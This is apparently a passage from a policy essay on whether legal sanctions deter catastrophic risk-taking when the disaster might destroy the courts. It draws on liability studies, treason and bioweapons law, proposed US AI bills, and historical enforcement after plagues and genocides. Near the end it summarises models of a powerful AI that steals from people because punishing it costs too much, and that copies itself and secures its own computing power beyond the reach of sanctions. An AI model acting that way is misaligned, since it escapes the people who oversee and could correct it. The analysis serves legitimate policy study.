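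Large firms had always had assets to lose, so the rule should have changed their behavior less. As expected, violations fell noticeably among small drillers and showed no meaningful change among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's research summary *Risky business* (2019). The evidence on blowouts is weaker because Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms and had to use statewide totals.

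These results suggest that the ability to escape liability had made the industry more dangerous, but they don't show that owners had planned to escape it. Some owners may have expected bankruptcy to cap their losses, while others may have been short of money for cement and never thought about bankruptcy. Part of the improvement also came from the worst firms leaving, which would have helped even if no remaining owner had changed their thinking.

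Sales of old wells might reveal more about foresight, since an owner can sell a well before having to pay to plug it. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tend to go to firms smaller than the seller. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had not been sold.

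Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, so a seller can save a lot of money by passing the job to a firm likely to go bankrupt. Sellers may also have an innocent motive, because small firms may run old wells more cheaply, and wells sold to them were more likely to stay in production. Both motives probably play a part, and the figures don't separate them cleanly.

The clearest evidence that companies look ahead comes from a US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, often long after a site has closed. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, federal appeals courts disagreed about when its parent company had to pay instead. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for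 example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, leaving parents liable only if they had abused the corporate form or had run the polluting facility themselves.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. It used reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies, and compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents gained protection, relative to the others.

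Akey and Appel also found that plants became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, while output and employment showed no detectable change. Pollution apparently rose because plants spent less on prevention, not because they produced more. The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, whose parents gained most from the new protection. Companies took less care almost as soon as the ruling changed who would pay years later if a subsidiary failed.

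The response is modest and may have another explanation. Akey and Appel note that the agency may have become reluctant to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries because it could expect to recover less. They also cite several studies whose results contradict the general idea that firms in financial trouble take bigger risks at other people's expense.

The evidence from both industries does not show how companies respond when the regulator itself may not survive. The defendant disappeared, or its money was out of reach, but the regulator was still there to plug the well or clean up the site. The costs were also small compared with those of a catastrophe. The average Superfund cleanup cost $43 million. Companies have long experience of costs like these, and their lawyers will tell them when a court has changed the rules. A company cannot look up what would probably happen to a legal system after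 an unprecedented disaster, so it may respond less than the plants Akey and Appel studied, or not at all.

A firm may also not survive its managers' misconduct. The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and William Carney argued in 1992 that managers are most tempted to commit securities fraud when they fear that their firm is failing. A manager who expects to lose their job soon has little to fear from dismissal or from a later penalty on the firm.

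This case is the closest of the business examples to one where the enforcer disappears, because the employer who would discipline the manager may no longer exist. But the fraud is usually an attempt to hide or delay the firm's collapse and seldom causes it. Prosecutors can also still act after the firm fails, so a manager who doesn't fear the employer may still fear prosecution.

### People who don't believe in the disaster

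Drillers know that wells leak, and chemical companies know that waste seeps into the ground. By contrast, many people who take catastrophic risks may think the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen. If so, a sanction imposed only after harm occurs would hardly deter them even if the legal system were certain to survive, and the possible loss of that system explains little about what they do.

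Suppose the company can gain $50 million by skipping a precaution and would face a $10 billion sanction after a disaster. The true chance of disaster is 1%, but the company believes it is 0.01%. The expected sanction, by its estimate, is $1 million if enforcement is certain and $300,000 if the enforcer has a 30% chance of surviving. Both amounts are less than the $50 million gain, so the company skips the precaution.

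Doubts about enforcement change the decision only for companies whose estimates of the risk fall within a certain range. The range starts at 0.5%, because a company that puts the risk lower would go ahead even if punishment were sure to follow. The upper limit depends on how likely the company thinks the enforcer is to survive.

| Enforcement survival, in the company's view | The threat deters if the company puts the chance of disaster above |
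| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 2% | 25% |

If institutions have a 30% chance of surviving the disaster, their possible loss explains the conduct only of companies that put the risk between 0.5% and 1.7%. If the chance of survival is 2%, the range extends up to 25%, so the argument could explain much more. How much it explains in practice depends on how many decision-makers have estimates in that range. None of the studies described here measured what people in charge of dangerous technologies believe about the risk of disaster or whether the courts would survive it.

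Those who take the risk are likely to have low estimates of the danger. If ten laboratories consider the same dangerous experiment and each makes its own estimate, the ones that go ahead will tend to be those that underestimated the danger, even if the estimates are accurate on average. Anyone who thought the danger was high would have a reason besides punishment to hold back, since they would want to stay alive.

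Research on the certainty of punishment finds that a slim chance of punishment deters poorly. Offenders may see only a slim chance because they think the courts are likely to collapse, or because they think the harm is very unlikely to happen. The finding is equally consistent with both explanations, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

*Crime deterrence* (2017), a Mapping Ignorance article about Chalfin and McCrary's review, repeats Durlauf and Nagin's suggestion that people tend to overestimate how likely rare events are. A company that does this might worry about a one in ten thousand risk. It might also exaggerate a small chance that the courts would survive, in which case losing most of the enforcement would weaken deterrence less than the true odds imply. The unavailability heuristic instead leads people to neglect disasters that have never happened. Which tendency is stronger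 probably depends on how easily people can picture the disaster.

The objection applies poorly to deliberate attackers, who presumably think they might succeed, but prison was never likely to deter most of them. The disagreement is about accidents and about people who take risks while hoping to avoid disaster.

Even when a company disbelieves a risk, doubtful enforcement may be part of the reason, because a company that expects to be punished for being wrong has an incentive to find out whether it is. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that skipping a precaution is safe and a 10% chance that skipping it carries a 5% risk of disaster. A study would settle which is true.

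If enforcement were certain, the 5% risk would mean an expected sanction of $500 million. Without the study, the company would gain nothing on average by going ahead, because the average expected sanction of $50 million equals the gain. With the study, it could go ahead only in the safe case, which is worth $45 million on average, so it would pay up to that much for the study.

If the company thinks the enforcer has a 30% chance of surviving, the study is worth only $10 million. At 2% the study is worth nothing, because the expected sanction would be just $10 million even in the dangerous case, and the company would go ahead whatever the study found. The company could then stay ignorant of the danger at no cost. An observer would see that it sincerely disbelieved in the danger, partly because the threat was weak.

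None of the studies tested whether companies investigate less when they expect to escape punishment. The drop in pollution prevention after *Bestfoods* is compatible with such an effect, but cutting back on prevention differs from declining to look for danger. The effect also requires some initial doubt about safety, because a director who is completely sure that the laboratory is safe would see no point in paying for a study, however secure the courts were.

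## Criminal penalties for the dangerous act instead of the harm

The argument's second premise is that the sanction comes only after the harm. Legislators can make this premise false by outlawing the dangerous act itself. If the law forbids running a pathogen laboratory without sealed rooms, a court can convict the director even though nothing has leaked. Economists who study law enforcement distinguish act-triggered sanctions like this one, which apply whether or not harm follows, from harm-triggered ones. A court can impose an act-triggered sanction before any catastrophe, so the sanction doesn't depend on the court surviving one.

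### Before the act, after the act and after the harm

Shavell, who modeled the judgment-proof problem, also compared making people pay after an accident with telling them beforehand what precautions to take, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than any regulator does. It also costs less to administer, since the courts act only after something goes wrong. Regulation works better when those people couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. They would also escape a lawsuit if the harm destroyed the courts, so this reasoning favors acting before the harm occurs.

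Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) divided early action into two kinds. The state can prevent the act, for example by refusing a laboratory a permit or seizing its samples, or it can punish those who commit it. Unlike prevention, which is a form of deterrence by denial, punishment is still a threat that the laboratory's director has to believe.

A penalty for the act can be much smaller than a penalty for the harm, because enforcers can impose it more often. If enforcers have a 30% chance of surviving the harm, a penalty for the harm must exceed about $16.7 billion to deter a company that can gain $50 million by skipping a precaution. If inspectors instead have a 40% chance of noticing the missing precaution, a fine of just over $125 million is enough, and the company can afford to pay it.

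The fine also deters a company that doesn't believe the disaster will happen, since it still has a 40% chance of being fined for the missing precaution. If disbelief is the more common reason for carelessness, this may be a bigger advantage than the fine not depending on the courts surviving a disaster.

Penalizing the dangerous act instead of the harm requires legislators to know in advance which acts are dangerous. Drunk driving is easy to ban because thousands of crashes have shown how dangerous it is. There is no similar evidence for an experiment that has never been tried, and the people who understand it best may be the ones who want to do it. Legislators who guess wrong will ban harmless work or leave dangerous work legal.

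### Treason

England's Treason Act of 1351, parts of which are still in force, made it treason to "compass or imagine" the king's death, meaning to plan or intend it. Prosecutors had to prove an overt act that showed the intention, but the king did not have to die. When the courts of Charles II tried the men who had beheaded his father, the charge was still compassing the king's death, and the beheading was used to prove it. The trial did not take place until 1660, after the king's enemies had governed for eleven years.

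The same Act made it treason to kill the king's judges while they were sitting in court. That offence required the judge's death, but another judge could try the killer. Killing the king, however, could interrupt the courts' authority, because medieval judges held their commissions from him personally. The commissions lapsed when he died, and his successor had to renew them. A plot that also removed the successor could leave nobody both authorized and willing to hold a trial.

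The reasoning is much older than the Act. In the historian Sallust's account of Catiline's plot to seize Rome in 63 BC, the senator Cato tells the Senate that it can prosecute other crimes once they have happened, but that if it fails to prevent this one, it will appeal to the courts in vain. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson similarly wrote that the government need not wait until a putsch is about to begin.

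It is less clear that the Parliament of 1351 was thinking this way. Treason was a breach of personal loyalty as well as a danger to the state, so plotting to kill one's lord was shameful even if the courts would survive his death. Landowners also wanted a narrow definition of treason, because a traitor's lands went to the king and royal judges had been stretching the offence to cover ordinary violence. The Act does show that a legal system can, for centuries, make it a crime to plot against its own head, whether or not the plot succeeds.

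### Attempts, endangerment and weapons

Most legal systems apply the same idea to lesser crimes. A person who shoots at somebody and misses is guilty of an attempt. Endangerment covers people who intend no harm. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on since 1962, makes it an offence to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. The offence is only a misdemeanor, however, and the Code's drafters were thinking of dangers to a few people.

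Attempt laws can also apply too late. In England, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man found in a school lavatory block, whose discarded bag held a knife, rope and tape, because he had not yet approached any pupil. If a court applied the same test to someone trying to release a pathogen, that person might not be guilty of an attempt until the flask was already open, when many more people could be in danger.

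For biological weapons, legislators have therefore made it a crime to take steps that come well before any harm. Since 1990, American law has threatened life imprisonment for knowingly developing, producing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, even if nobody falls ill. But when an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995, prosecutors could not easily show that he meant to use them as a weapon, so they convicted him of fraud for misleading the supplier. In 2001, Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose.

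The earlier the law intervenes before the harm, the more time the courts have, but the harder it is to judge guilt. A murder has a victim, and an attempted murder usually has a weapon and a motive, but a flask of bacteria looks the same whether a researcher or a terrorist is holding it.

Punishing an early step can also weaken an offender's incentive to prevent later harm. Someone who already faces life in prison for making a banned pathogen has no further legal reason to store it safely or destroy it. Legislators can restore that incentive by reserving the heaviest penalty for the most dangerous steps. They can also excuse people who stop in time, as the Model Penal Code does for anyone who voluntarily and completely abandons an attempt.

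### Postericide

These offences belong to national law and mostly concern particular weapons. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a general international crime, "postericide", in *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017). It would cover intentional or reckless conduct capable of causing the near-extinction of humanity. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so it wouldn't cover a company that endangered everybody out of greed.

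Because McKinnon defines the crime by the danger an act creates, prosecutors would not have to wait for a near extinction that they might not survive. The definition covers recklessness as well as intention, which matters because people who might risk human extinction for profit are probably more common than the few who want to cause it.

Courts would find "fit to bring about" hard to apply. Plenty of conduct contributes slightly to a global danger, and a court would have to decide how large a contribution counts and how likely the catastrophe must be. Climate change is an especially hard case because so many people have contributed to it. A single laboratory working with one pathogen would be easier to judge. No international court has jurisdiction over postericide, and states would have to agree to create the crime.

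### Two approaches to AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would apply criminal penalties of this kind to AI. The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

The bill would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or a system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, says that disempowerment includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.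 Under that definition the bill, like treason law, would forbid preparing something that could remove the government that prosecutes the crime.

The ban would also apply well before superintelligence exists. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even for use only inside a company, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

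Cappelletti reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. They would cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer could not avoid them simply by saying it never meant to build a banned system.

Separately, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department and, as Roll Call reports, its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department could prevent a release by refusing approval, with the threat of prison backing its refusal.

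Another bill relies on fines. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, and developers would owe at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. At the minimum rate, a company that gained $50 million by ignoring the programme would lose that gain in 50 days if the courts were working normally.

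Anthropic, an AI developer, circulated a different kind of bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This case too would come before the harm, so the court would still exist to hear it. But the government could not win until the danger was close, and by then the court might have little time to act.

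A risk can be enormous without being imminent. For example, a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people five years from now amounts to ten million expected deaths. In *Dennis*, the Supreme Court borrowed a test from Judge Learned Hand, who asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction. Under that test, a remote danger can justify a restriction if it is large enough. In 1969 the Court adopted a much stricter rule for political speech, under which the government can punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. The reason for the stricter rule is that officials who may act on remote dangers can find one almost anywhere. That concern is also relevant to AI training, though training a system is different from making a speech.

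### Whether enforcement comes first

A penalty for the dangerous act avoids the problem of a destroyed court only if the court acts before the harm occurs. Suppose enforcement comes an average of 12 months after the act begins, and the act, if nobody stops it, causes the harm after an average of 36 months. If neither event affects the timing of the other, and the weekly chance of each, while it hasn't yet happened, stays constant, then the chance that enforcement comes first is the average time to harm divided by the sum of the two averages. Here that is 36 ÷ (36 + 12), or 75%. If the harm takes only 3 months on average, the chance drops to 3 ÷ (3 + 12), or 20%.

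Assuming constant rates favors the enforcer when the harm is fast, because it implies that some investigations succeed in the first few weeks. In the last column below, enforcement always takes exactly its average time, while the harm still arrives at a constant rate.

| Average time to enforcement | Average time to harm | Enforcement first, constant rates | Enforcement first, fixed enforcement time |
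| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 36 months | 75% | 72% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 50% | 37% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 20% | 2% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 75% | 72% |

The bottom row shows the effect of requiring that the risk be imminent. If the government can act only when the harm is about 3 months away, the court has to decide within about a month to have the same chance as a slower court with three years. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but they would have to rely on disputed evidence about a technology that few of them understand.

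These percentages apply only to acts that will lead to disaster unless somebody intervenes, and most careless acts never lead to one. If skipping a precaution has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, inspectors have all the time they need in the other 99% of cases. Even if the disaster takes only 3 months, the overall chance that it comes before enforcement is 0.8%, so the company's 40% chance of a fine falls only to about 39.7%. How quickly a disaster would arrive therefore matters little for deterring a careless company, but a great deal for deterring a group that is trying to cause one and will probably succeed.

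International prosecutions are especially slow. Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader and the first person the International Criminal Court convicted, arrived in its custody in March 2006 and heard the verdict six years later. If a postericide case took that long, and the harm took 36 months on average, the verdict would come before the harm only a third of the time. But an arrest can come much sooner, and it may stop the project.

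An arrest achieves less if other people are running the same risk. Suppose ten laboratories are doing equally dangerous work, each would take 36 months on average to cause a disaster, and only one is in a country that enforces a ban. If enforcement there takes 12 months on average, it has about a 23% chance of reaching that laboratory before any of the ten causes a disaster, compared with 75% if the laboratory were alone. Its director might also expect a disaster at one of the other nine to cut short a 20-year sentence. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a domestic pause on AI without an international agreement.

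### Secrecy

When a dangerous act harms no one, there is no victim to report it to the police. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had begun trying to spread botulinum toxin in 1990. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in Tokyo. Neighbors complained about the smell, but the bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain, and the authorities did not discover that the cult had sprayed anthrax. In 1994 the cult killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. Police did not raid its main compound until two days after the subway attack.

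The delay was due partly to secrecy and partly to the law. Japan had no specific ban on making sarin until the month after the subway attack, so discovering the cult's chemical plant would not by itself have proved a crime. An earlier ban probably wouldn't have deterred the cult's leaders, but it would have given the police grounds for a raid that could have stopped them.

Large AI projects are harder to hide than a cult's laboratory because they need huge numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But a data centre with 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. An inspector who visited once a year would usually arrive after the training had finished. The company would still be breaking the ban on possession if the finished system had one of the listed traits, but by then somebody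 might have copied it.

### Vague definitions

An inspector can at least measure the number of operations, but the precursor traits are much vaguer. The bill defines one as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors' press release credits today's models with some of the listed abilities. According to the release, these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. If that is right, the leading developers would be breaking the law on the day it took effect.

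Sanders and Casar may regard that as the purpose of the bill, since they want to stop the most advanced work. But Casar has also said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so a developer who wanted to obey it would need to know which ones it covers. Reason notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating the research.

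American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down for this reason a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine how people ordinarily commit a crime and then guess how risky that is. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. A ban on AI systems could therefore survive if prosecutors had to prove what a particular system can do, but they would have more trouble proving what its abilities "could lead to".

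A vague law may deter cautious companies from anything that might be illegal but fail to deter the bolder companies that most need restraining. Those companies may conclude that prosecutors will never risk a trial they could lose.

### Wrongful punishment

Investigators more easily suspect the wrong person when nothing has yet gone wrong. After the Matsumoto attack, the police spent months suspecting Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had reported the poisoning and kept pesticide chemicals at home. The gas had put his wife in a coma. In 2004 the American artist Steven Kurtz called an ambulance when his wife died of heart failure, and the police saw the laboratory equipment he used in his art. Federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over $256 worth of harmless bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case four years after it began.

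Such mistakes are hard to avoid when offenders are rare. Suppose one laboratory in 1,000 is secretly making a weapon, and an inspection catches 90% of guilty laboratories but wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Inspecting 1,000 laboratories would flag about eleven, and about ten of those would be innocent. Inspectors can reduce the harm by treating a flag as a reason to investigate further, but the enforcer may not have much time for that.

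Punishing the innocent also weakens the threat. If the company has a 40% chance of a fine when it skips the precaution and a 5% chance when it takes it, skipping the precaution raises the chance of a fine by only 35 percentage points, so the fine needed to deter it rises from $125 million to about $143 million. Scientists may also give up useful research that resembles the banned kind, including work on vaccines.

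The argument from catastrophe can also be used to justify punishment without trial. Cato used it to urge the Senate to execute five captured conspirators at once, and the consul Cicero had them strangled that evening. Five years later, a law banished anyone who had put citizens to death without trial, and Cicero went into exile. Cato's reasoning supports acting before the plot succeeds, but it does not show that a trial was impossible, since the men were already in custody and the courts were still working.

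### Offenders who expect to win

An act-triggered sanction deters least when the offender expects success to bring protection, whether by taking over the state or by controlling a technology that nobody can resist. Such an offender fears only punishment that arrives before the plot succeeds. With a 20-year sentence, the timings above and certain capture unless the plot succeeds first, an offender who needs about 36 months faces an expected 15 years in prison. One who needs about 3 months faces an expected 4 years, and may accept that for an 80% chance of ruling the country.

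The threat of prosecution can fail to deter a developer that sincerely believes, even wrongly, that its system will soon be so valuable that no government would dare to prosecute. Raising the maximum sentence would do little to change that belief. Catching offenders sooner would help more. If detection took one month on average and the offender needed three to finish, the offender would have only a 25% chance of finishing first.

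Such projects usually need other people, who may not share the leader's confidence. The Sanders and Casar bill would apply to anyone who funds or builds a banned system. An investor or engineer with an ordinary stake has less to gain from success than the founder does, and may be unwilling to risk prison. One of them might also report the project, which would speed up enforcement.

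## Who could punish after a catastrophe, and whether they would

Some harms will happen before any court acts, no matter how early the law allows it to act. Whether the threat of punishment can deter them then depends on the argument's third premise, that the harm may leave nobody able or willing to impose the sanction. Either ability or willingness can fail without the other. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty allows it to take a case when the country concerned is unwilling or unable to prosecute, and inability includes the "total or substantial collapse" of that country's courts.

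A catastrophe can remove the ability to punish by destroying institutions, temporarily disabling them, or putting the offender in charge of them. Past plagues, wars and coups give some idea of how often each of these conditions lasts long enough to protect the offender.

### Courts that outlasted the Black Death

The plague reached England in 1348. *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?* (Rosenberg, 2024) cites an estimate that the plague killed about 40% of Europeans between 1347 and 1352, and more than half the population of Britain within two years.

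King Edward III postponed the parliament due to meet in January 1349, and his chancellor died that May. By the end of June the king had appointed a new chancellor and issued the Ordinance of Labourers, which held wages at pre-plague levels and punished people who refused work. Parliament strengthened it with a statute in 1351. The next year, justices fined thousands of people in Essex alone for breaking these laws.

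The plague killed people but left buildings standing, and Rosenberg notes that the deaths were not concentrated in any social or occupational group. The survivors therefore included people who could replace the dead judges and clerks. The justices also had a strong reason to enforce these particular laws, because most of them were landowners who would have to pay the higher wages that workers could demand now that labor was scarce.

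Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a global catastrophe implies a similar death rate, so deaths on that scale would not necessarily end courts. But modern courts depend on electricity, payrolls and forensic laboratories, while a medieval court could work with a few literate men and some parchment. A nuclear war would also destroy buildings and records, which the plague left intact.

A court that survives a disaster may still be unable to find out who caused it. English courts enforced wage laws but did not try anyone for causing the plague. Where officials did look for a culprit, they punished innocent people. In Savoy in 1348 they tortured Jews into confessing that they had poisoned wells, and towns along the Rhine then massacred their Jewish communities.

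### Outsiders and successors

When a country's courts fail, other countries may put its leaders on trial. The Nazis had controlled Germany's courts for twelve years when the German state collapsed in May 1945. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union then set up a tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried 22 leading Nazis and convicted 19. Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels had escaped trial by killing themselves.

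In Rwanda in 1994, the organizers of the genocide and their followers killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. By the end, most of the country's judges were dead or had fled. The UN Security Council created a tribunal in neighboring Tanzania, which convicted about sixty people, including Rwanda's prime minister during the genocide. The genocide had disabled Rwanda's own legal system but not destroyed it. The new government rebuilt it and set up community courts, which had heard more than a million cases by 2012.

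The punisher may not exist yet when the offender acts. Israel, founded in 1948, tried Adolf Eichmann in 1961 for organizing the deportation of Jews during the Second World War. An offender who expects to escape punishment must therefore believe that no enforcer will reach him for the rest of his life, not just that the present courts will collapse.

Delay weakens some threats. For a company that can earn 8% a year on its money, a fine due in ten years costs less than half as much as the same fine today. Witnesses may also die or offenders disappear in the meantime.

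It is harder to say whether the threat of punishment by outsiders deters anyone. In 1943 the Allies publicly warned that they would pursue those responsible for Nazi atrocities to "the uttermost ends of the earth". German and Hungarian officials still deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary between May and July 1944, most of them to their deaths at Auschwitz. Hungary's ruler, Miklós Horthy, halted the deportations that July, after foreign governments had protested and threatened punishment. Germany was also clearly losing the war by then, so the threat may have influenced a wavering ally, though it had not stopped committed Nazis.

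Having other countries that could punish an offender helps less if one disaster can disable them all. Suppose ten countries could each try an offender, and each has a 30% chance of still having working courts after the disaster. If each country's chance is independent of the others', the chance that at least one can hold a trial is about 97%. If the courts either all survive or all fail, it is 30%. A regional war is closer to the first case, and a pandemic that reaches every country is closer to the second.

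Outsiders also have to catch the offender. In both Germany and Rwanda, the people responsible for the killing had lost a war. If they had won, a foreign tribunal could have done little more than issue warrants.

### When the offender controls the enforcer

Treason law punishes plotting partly because a successful plotter may control the courts. Judges sometimes confirm the new ruler's position, as in 1958, when Pakistan's Supreme Court held that a successful coup was a lawful way to change the constitution.

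Such protection can end. General Kenan Evren was 63 when he led a coup in Turkey in 1980, and the constitution adopted under his rule gave the coup's leaders immunity. Voters removed the immunity in 2010, and a court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2014, when he was 96. He died the next year, before his appeal was over. The prospect of a sentence 34 years later would do little to deter a 63-year-old general from leading a coup.

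Unlike human rulers, an AI system that took control might never die or lose power. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models when people could deter such a system. The AI in the model places no value on human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people either do nothing or use some of their own resources to punish it and take the zinc back. The AI does best if it steals and escapes punishment, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and people punish it.

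Suppose an AI can either trade for people's zinc or steal it. If it steals, people lose 100 if they do nothing, but only 40 if they punish the AI and recover the zinc. They will punish it, and the AI foresees this, so it trades. Now suppose the AI has become so powerful that people would lose 150 by punishing it. They will put up with the theft, so the AI steals. The threat fails even though every government is still standing, because carrying it out would leave people worse off than accepting the theft.

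Thompson argues that other incentives could restrain an AI that nobody can punish. If several equally strong AIs rule different areas, people can move away from the greediest one. A single dominant AI might tax people instead of robbing them, so that they keep producing. Suppose it could take either 100 this year and 10 in each later year, or 30 every year. It would choose 30 every year if it valued next year's income at about 78% or more of this year's. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay in advance for goods, because people who expected a theft would produce only what they needed to live.

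None of these incentives is a punishment in the usual sense, and people do worse as the AI's position strengthens. The incentives also depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson answers that even an AI better at everything would gain by leaving routine work to people and using its own capacity for harder tasks. That argument assumes the people will be there regardless. An AI that could replace them might get more from the land and energy that keep them alive than from their work.

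Generous, Cook and Pruet, of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, are more pessimistic about incentives in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). They point out that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behavior. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to do this, and that sanctions, lawsuits and even force may stop working once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power. Thompson, by contrast, expects an AI with any goal to economize and so respond to costs. Both accounts imply that governments could not deter a sufficiently powerful AI by threatening to punish it.

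### Catastrophes that leave no enforcer

Enforcement after a catastrophe depends less on its scale than on whether anyone remains unaffected and whether institutions recover within the offender's lifetime.

| What happens to the institutions | If it happens in one country | If it happens in every country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroyed | Foreign courts or a new government can punish | Nobody can punish unless survivors build new courts in the offender's lifetime |
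| Disabled for a time | Foreign courts can act first, and local courts later | Punishment comes late, and evidence may be lost |
| Captured by the offender | Other states can punish an offender who travels or loses power | Nobody can punish until the offender loses control |

Nobody could punish the offender if the harm killed everyone, if organized government disappeared everywhere for the rest of the offender's life, or if the offender gained lasting control of every state. Most possible global catastrophes would meet none of these conditions. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would probably leave somebody able to hold a trial. The laboratory director could count on escaping punishment only if the leak were much worse than that, or if nobody could trace it.

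### Why anyone would carry out a pointless punishment

The people in Thompson's model get their zinc back when they punish the AI, so punishing it can leave them better off than doing nothing. Punishment cannot bring back people killed in a catastrophe. If the stolen zinc were also unrecoverable, people would lose 100 by doing nothing and 140 by punishing the AI. They would be better off doing nothing even if punishment added only a tiny loss.

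Strategists met this problem in its starkest form with nuclear weapons. The reasoning goes step by step:

1. A surprise attack has destroyed most of a country's cities, but some of its missiles are left.
2. Firing them would bring nobody back. It would kill millions of people who had no part in the attack, and might provoke another strike.
3. Leaders who care only about the consequences of their choice therefore do not fire.
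4. The attacker works this out in advance and expects no retaliation.
5. The threat does not deter the attack.

Zagare (2023) considers classical deterrence theory logically flawed because it assumes that leaders are rational but needs the attacker to believe that they would retaliate irrationally. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (2022) discusses a related criticism, that officials who truly intend to retaliate must be immoral, irrational or both.

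A surviving court is in a better position to punish than a surviving missile crew, because trying a laboratory director, unlike a retaliatory strike, does not kill millions of bystanders. A trial can also stop the director from doing the same thing again and warn other laboratories still running the risk. The court can delay the trial until food and fuel are less scarce.

People also punish when they gain little practical benefit from it. UN members spent well over a billion dollars on the Rwanda tribunal. In 2022 a German court convicted a 97-year-old woman who had worked as a secretary in a Nazi concentration camp. So if a court survives and knows who is guilty, unwillingness to punish is probably a smaller obstacle than inability. Willingness is less certain in the nuclear case, because the punishment would itself be a catastrophe.

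### Forces that survive a first strike

A country cannot retaliate with weapons that the attack has destroyed. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that two countries with hydrogen bombs would not automatically deter each other, because deterring an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it". Many commentators in the late 1950s assumed that they would.

Wohlstetter took up a journalist's example in which the Soviet Union had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. The journalist thought that even then only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving, even in a strong shelter at a separate site. An attacker could counter further dispersal for much less than it cost the defender, because a missile costing perhaps $16 million could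 destroy an unprotected squadron costing half a billion.

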